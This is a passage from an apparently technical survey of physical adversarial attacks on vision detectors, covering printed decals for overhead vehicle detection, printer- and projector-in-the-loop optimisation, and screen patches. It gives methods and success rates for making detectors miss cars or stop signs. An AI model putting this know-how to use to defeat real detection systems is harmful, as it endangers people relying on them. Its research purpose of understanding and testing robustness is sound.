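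Training time also affects the result. After 1,000 steps, the free and constrained decals scored 0.171 and 0.147 on a smaller set of views, a difference of about nine vehicle views. After 3,000 steps, the gap on the full set was 0.138. The sets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but free pixels probably need longer to reach full strength because there are so many more of them. If so, a short experiment would understate how much the constraints weaken the attack.

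In another pair of decals, also 2 metres wide, the rate for near-overhead views fell from 0.555 to 0.223. The constrained decal was trained for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 and had larger regions of uniform colour. The extra training should have helped it, but the larger regions may have hurt it.

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) isolates the choice of colours more directly. It tests blocky camouflage that covers whole vehicles except the windows. One version optimised a limited set of colours, while another was restricted to five colours taken from the background images. The researchers counted the vehicles that a detector missed only with the camouflage, subtracted those that it found only with the camouflage, and divided by the number it had found originally.

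| Texture | Renderer used for optimisation | More realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser chooses the colours | 68.39% | 42.15% |
| Five fixed colours | 12.70% | 44.64% |
| Five fixed colours, random layout, windows covered | 3.16% | 20.24% |

Fixing the colours made the attack 56 points less effective in the renderer used for the optimisation, but no less effective in the more realistic one. When the colours were free, the optimiser may have exploited something peculiar to the simpler renderer, much as it can exploit errors in a colour map. The two textures were also optimised with different weights on the target detectors, which could account for part of the difference. Still, the apparent loss from a fixed palette in one simulation may be a poor guide to the loss elsewhere. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues took the five colours from the landscape, not from a printer, and didn't produce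 a physical version.

### Twenty-one pairs of toy-car photographs

Shrestha and colleagues printed the measured-palette decal in miniature and stuck it on two die-cast toy vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without the decal from the same position, under three kinds of light. If the distance is scaled down by the same factor as the vehicle, the toy appears as large in the picture as the real vehicle would, so a close photograph of a toy can imitate a drone's view of a real vehicle.

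Of 24 pairs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the decal and in all 21 with it. The highest success rate that would still produce no successes in 21 independent trials 5 per cent of the time is

$$p_{max}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx0.133.$$

The researchers therefore report an upper bound of 0.133 with 95 per cent confidence. But the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and pairs from the same position are likely to give the same result. If the pairs count as seven independent trials, the bound rises to about 0.35.

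The test couldn't have revealed much about the effect of printing, because the simulated attack on detectors was already weak. The researchers compare their bound with a simulated near-overhead rate of 0.121, but don't explain which model it refers to. If the true rate were 0.121, 21 independent trials would produce no successes about 7 per cent of the time. The example photographs show RetinaNet's detections, and that model's overall simulated rate was only 0.051. At that rate, 21 trials would produce no successes a third of the time, even if printing had not weakened the decal at all.

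The toys were also unusually easy to detect. In 20 of the 24 photographs without a decal, the detector's confidence was at least 0.95, so a decal would have to lower it by at least 0.45 to bring it down to 0.5. The only success in the session was on a photograph that started at 0.57. The researchers left this success out of the bound because the photograph was taken from a closer position than the simulation covered. They had also hoped to test segmentation, where the decal was stronger, but SegFormer-B0 segmented the toy well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs.

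Several other things changed between the simulation and the photographs. The decal lay in a pickup's cargo bed instead of on a roof, and the toys stood indoors or on a driveway. The camera and lighting differed from the scanner's, as they would in any real use. The print file may also have caused errors, because the researchers don't mention replacing the scanned colours with the colour values originally sent to the printer. Without that step, the printer would have dulled the colours twice.

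They printed neither the cube decal nor the unoptimised cargo marking, so the photographs can't show whether the measured palette helped. They estimate that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would take about a hundred pairs. Comparing two palettes would probably take more, since the difference between them is likely to be smaller.

The lack of successes on toys doesn't rule out printed attacks seen from above. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that patches on or near real cars reduced an overhead detector's performance. However, Shrestha and colleagues cite two other overhead studies in which patches were much less effective in print than on screen.

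## Optimising with the real device in the loop

Designers fit a colour map before they start on the patch, so any error in the map ends up in the finished design. An attacker with a printer and camera can skip the map and instead print the patch, photograph it, adjust it and print it again. Each photograph contains the true colour changes. But printing is slow, and the attacker can't compute gradients through a printer. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues avoided the delay by replacing the printer with a projector.

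### Counting changed pixels

They first tested ordinary prints. They optimised patches digitally against the detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN for five objects, including a model car and a cup, and printed them on an industrial Xerox that costs about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patch and 0.90 with the printed one, so the prints lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital patches did.

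Biton and colleagues compared three digital patches with photographs of their prints taken by three cameras. On average, 99.34 per cent of the pixels differed. They present this as evidence of colour errors in printing, but the count treats a change of one level the same as a change of a hundred. If a printer shifts every pixel in a 100-pixel patch by one level, the count is 100 per cent. If another printer shifts ten of those pixels by 100 levels and reproduces the rest exactly, the count is only 10 per cent, although the average error is ten times as large.

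Camera noise inflates the count further. When the researchers photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds, 78.26 per cent of pixels differed between consecutive photographs, so most pixels would probably have counted as different even with a perfect print.

The largest single difference averaged 221 levels for the prints, against 75 for the unchanged scene, but one misaligned edge could produce a value that high. The study also gives the square root of the summed squared differences, which averaged 14,218 for the prints. The paper doesn't give the image size, so the typical error can't be calculated from this figure. It would be 27 levels in an image of 300 × 300 pixels, but only 8 in one of 1,000 × 1,000.

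This last measure did depend on the camera. For the first patch, it was about 15,800 with two of the cameras and 11,100 with an iPhone, although all three photographed the same print. Averaging several photographs and reporting the mean shift in each colour channel would have separated a consistent colour error from the noise.

### A projector in place of the printer

The PAPLA framework starts by projecting a random patch onto the object. A camera photographs the scene, the detector processes the photograph, and an existing attack method updates the patch for the next projection. The attacker leaves the finished patch projected on the object, so no later printing step can weaken it.

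A projector makes it practical to optimise with the real device in the loop. At one second per step, a thousand steps take 17 minutes. If each step instead took two minutes to print and photograph, they would take 33 hours and use a thousand sheets of paper.

The paper doesn't explain how the gradient gets from the photograph back to the projector's pixels. The detector supplies a gradient for each photographed pixel, but an exact update also requires knowing how each projected value changes the photograph. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, so measuring each one's effect separately would take 7,500 extra photographs per step, and camera noise could hide the small effects. The program may have applied each photographed pixel's gradient to the matching projected pixel.

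### A gradient that skips the printer

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* describes this shortcut, the straight-through estimator, and uses it with a real printer. Let d stand for everything that printing, photographing and cropping do to an image x with perturbation δ. The program calculates the loss on the real photograph, d(x + δ), but calculates the gradient as if d had changed nothing:

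$$\nabla_\delta J\big(f(d(x+\delta))\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_{x'}J\big(f(x')\big)\Big|_{x'=d(x+\delta)}$$

If a blue value of 200 in the file appears as 150 in the photograph, the program computes the gradient at 150. If that gradient points towards more blue, the program raises the 200 in the file, and it can do this without a model of how 200 became 150.

The researchers, most of them at Intel, argue that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. The gradient's sign should therefore be right even if its size is wrong, and the attacks they tested on paper use only the sign. They say that the sign is always accurate, which goes too far. Raising a digital blue value reduces the yellow ink, and real yellow ink absorbs a little green light as well as blue. Suppose the photographed blue rises by 0.4 and the green by 0.1 for each unit of digital blue, while the loss changes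 by −0.1 per unit of photographed blue and +0.6 per unit of green. The true gradient is

$$0.4\times(-0.1)+0.1\times0.6=+0.02,$$

but the estimator gives −0.1 and moves the pixel the wrong way. This happens only when another channel outweighs the pixel's own, so most updates may still be right.

The estimator has an advantage over an accurate colour map outside the gamut, where the map's gradient is zero. If less blue would reduce the loss, the estimator keeps lowering an unprintable blue value until the print begins to change. If more blue would reduce the loss, the estimator raises the digital value to its limit without changing the print.

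### Faint perturbations on 113 sheets

To test the method, the Intel researchers repeated the photo experiment of Kurakin and colleagues with six photographs on one sheet. They used a Canon colour laser printer, a hand-held iPhone 13 Pro and ResNet-50, a classifier of everyday objects. Their iterative attack took 12 steps, each followed by a new print and photograph. They printed 113 sheets in total, including those for the comparison attacks, which they optimised only on digital files.

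The table shows how many of the six printed images the classifier still labelled correctly. It had labelled five correctly before the attack.

| Largest change per colour value | Fast method, file only | Fast method, printer in loop | Iterative, file only | Iterative, printer in loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With a limit of 4 levels out of 255, the iterative attack fooled the classifier on every print. In the 2016 experiment, about half the perturbations from a similar iterative method stopped working at this strength. Faint perturbations can therefore work in print if the optimiser gets feedback on which of its changes reach the photograph.

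The sample is tiny, and the largest improvement is three images. The researchers photographed each sheet once and didn't try the finished perturbations with another printer or camera. The perturbations do seem to depend on the device. At a limit of 4, the classifier correctly labelled three of the six unprinted files made with the printer in the loop, but none of the six made using only files.

Misalignment also limits the method. If the cropped photograph is off by one pixel, the program applies each gradient to a neighbouring pixel. The researchers give imperfect cropping as one likely reason their physical attack remained weaker than a digital one.

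One paper tested patches only in CARLA, a driving simulator, and printed none of them, although it describes the results as attacks in the physical world. The program computed the loss from the simulator's full rendering, including lighting and materials, and the gradient through a simple perspective transformation. A detector's average precision was 43.29 per cent with an ordinary picture in the patch's place. An unrestricted patch optimised this way reduced it to zero, but one optimised without the renderer's effects reduced it only to 38.73 per cent. Both patches used the same optimiser, step size and number of steps, so ignoring the imaging process removed most of the attack's strength.

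### What the projected light does by itself

PAPLA lowered YOLOv3's confidence on the real objects much more than the printed patches did. Biton and colleagues tested PAPLA with one lens of a stereo camera, and then with both, where they counted the higher of the two scores.

| Object | Printed patch, one lens | Projected patch, one lens | Projected patch, both lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
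| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The higher scores in the last column suggest that a small change of viewpoint can weaken the attack considerably.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of optimising on photographs, because a projector also brightens the object and spills light around the patch. Projected patches changed the image about four times as much as printed ones, by the summed measure used for the prints. They also seem to disturb detectors in ways unrelated to the optimisation. A patch optimised against Faster R-CNN lowered that detector's confidence in the plant by 41.6 per cent, but made YOLOv11, which it had not targeted, miss the plant entirely. The study reports no control using plain white light or a random pattern, which would have shown how much of this came from the light alone.

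In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) optimised their attack with a real projector and camera in the loop. They projected a grid containing one coloured pixel onto toy figures and searched for the position and colour that most reduced a classifier's confidence. They used differential evolution, which needs no gradient. It keeps a population of candidates, tests each by projecting and photographing it, and builds new candidates from the better ones. The search took 200 photographs per object. This method suits a pattern described by a position and a colour, but a full patch has thousands of values and would probably need far more photographs.

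For a toy aeroplane, the average probability of the correct class fell from 1.00 to 0.15 under plain white light, 0.11 with a random pixel and 0.13 during the search. For a toy dog, it fell from 0.99 to 0.51, 0.48 and 0.39 under the same three conditions. The search averages include poor early candidates, so they understate the best pattern's effect. Still, white light alone caused most of the drop. Although the experiment optimised only one pixel, it predates Biton and colleagues' claim to have taken "the first step" in learning attacks entirely in the physical domain.

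Biton and colleagues' distance test makes the missing control more important. In 81 runs on the model car, the median drop in confidence was 0.65 per cent with the camera at half a metre, 15.91 per cent at one metre and 76.53 per cent at 1.5 metres. Beyond that, the detector missed the car even without a patch. The attack therefore worked best near the limit of the detector's range, at 1.5 metres, which is the distance used for the car results in the table.

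### The projector's gamut

A projector can add light to a surface but cannot remove any. If the room supplies an amount a of red light, the projector adds p, and the surface reflects a fraction r, the camera receives red light in proportion to

$$r(a+p).$$

When *a* is 0.3 and *p* ranges from 0 to 1, a white surface that reflects 90 per cent of red light can send between 0.27 and 1.17 to the camera, while a blue surface that reflects 10 per cent can send only 0.03 to 0.13. The same projector output therefore gives the attacker very little control over red on the blue surface.

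This agrees with Biton and colleagues' results on six cups that differed only in colour. The projected patch removed all of the detector's confidence on the white, light grey and yellow cups, but only 78 per cent on green, 46 per cent on orange and 45 per cent on blue. A printed patch largely avoids this problem because it covers the cup's colour.

Outdoors, PAPLA made a detector miss a parked car and lowered its confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. The scores fluctuated during optimisation because each update depended on noise in the scene as well as on the patch. PAPLA needs a stationary object with a solid surface, and a clear line of sight from the projector.

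Most projector attacks keep the device out of the loop. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, call the real process of projecting and photographing highly inefficient even for gradient-free search, and replace it with a neural network trained on pairs of projected and photographed images. They took the idea from *SPAA* (2020), which needs only one live projection and photograph once the network is trained. *SPAA* also explains that designers shouldn't first compute an ideal photograph and then look for a projection that would produce it, because the photograph may contain colours that no projection can produce on that object.

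These networks have to reproduce more than an ordinary colour map does. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) report in *Optical Adversarial Attack* that conventional attacks fail unless the designer corrects for the projector's non-linear response and for the way reflection varies across the scene. Moving the camera can also weaken the attack, so *VIPA* (2026) optimises one projection for several viewpoints within a trained simulation.

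### Screens without a printability penalty

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) dropped the non-printability score (NPS) in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* because a screen can show many colours that a printer cannot. Bagley and colleagues later did the same in their screen tests.

Hoory and colleagues attached screens to the back and side of a car and changed the displayed patches as the camera moved around it. They optimised the patches digitally, keeping a smoothness term and adding random noise and changes of brightness and contrast. In an underground car park, with their best set of patches, YOLOv2 failed to recognise the car in 80 per cent of frames across a quarter-circle of viewpoints. They give no failure rate for the car with ordinary pictures on its screens, so the share of failures caused by the patches is unknown.

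Colours still change when an attack drops the penalty and uses a screen. A screen has its own gamut, set by its red, green and blue elements, its black level and its maximum brightness. The camera then changes the colours again, as it does with a print. The screen attack by Chahe and colleagues failed without a two-layer network that modelled these changes, whereas Hoory and colleagues needed only random noise and random changes in brightness and contrast. Chahe and colleagues may have needed the network because producing a false stop sign is harder than making a detector fail to recognise a car, and because they used only a seven-inch screen.

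Sunlight reduced the success of Hoory and colleagues' attack from 80 to 23.2 per cent. Reflected light adds roughly the same amount to every part of a screen. If white emits 300 units of light, black emits 0.3, and the glass reflects R, the contrast ratio is

$$\frac{300+R}{0.3+R}.$$

When R is 3, as it might be in a dim garage, the ratio is about 92. When R is 300, the ratio is only 2 and the pattern looks washed out. A matt print keeps its contrast because its dark and light areas brighten in the same proportion.

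### Measurements, access and dependence

| Method | Measurements | Access to the scene | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted colour map | One photographed chart | To photograph the chart in matching light | Printer, material, camera and light |
| Printer in the loop | A print and a photograph at each step | Throughout optimisation, or a close copy of the scene | Printer, material, camera, light and exact alignment |
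| Projector in the loop | A photograph at each step | Throughout optimisation and the attack | Projector, surface, viewpoint and room light |
| Trained projector simulation | A set of projected and photographed images | To collect the images and project the patch | As above, plus the accuracy of the simulation |
| Screen with random variation | No colour measurements | To place the screen | Screen brightness, glare and how well the variation matches the camera |

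Optimising on photographs avoids the errors of a fitted map, but it can overfit the patch to one camera and one light. An attacker who doesn't control the victim's camera has to optimise with a substitute, but neither the Intel researchers nor Biton and colleagues tested their finished designs on a different camera. Averaging the gradient over several cameras and lights would be a physical form of expectation over transformation (EOT). With three cameras and three lights, a printed patch would need nine photographs per step but only one print.
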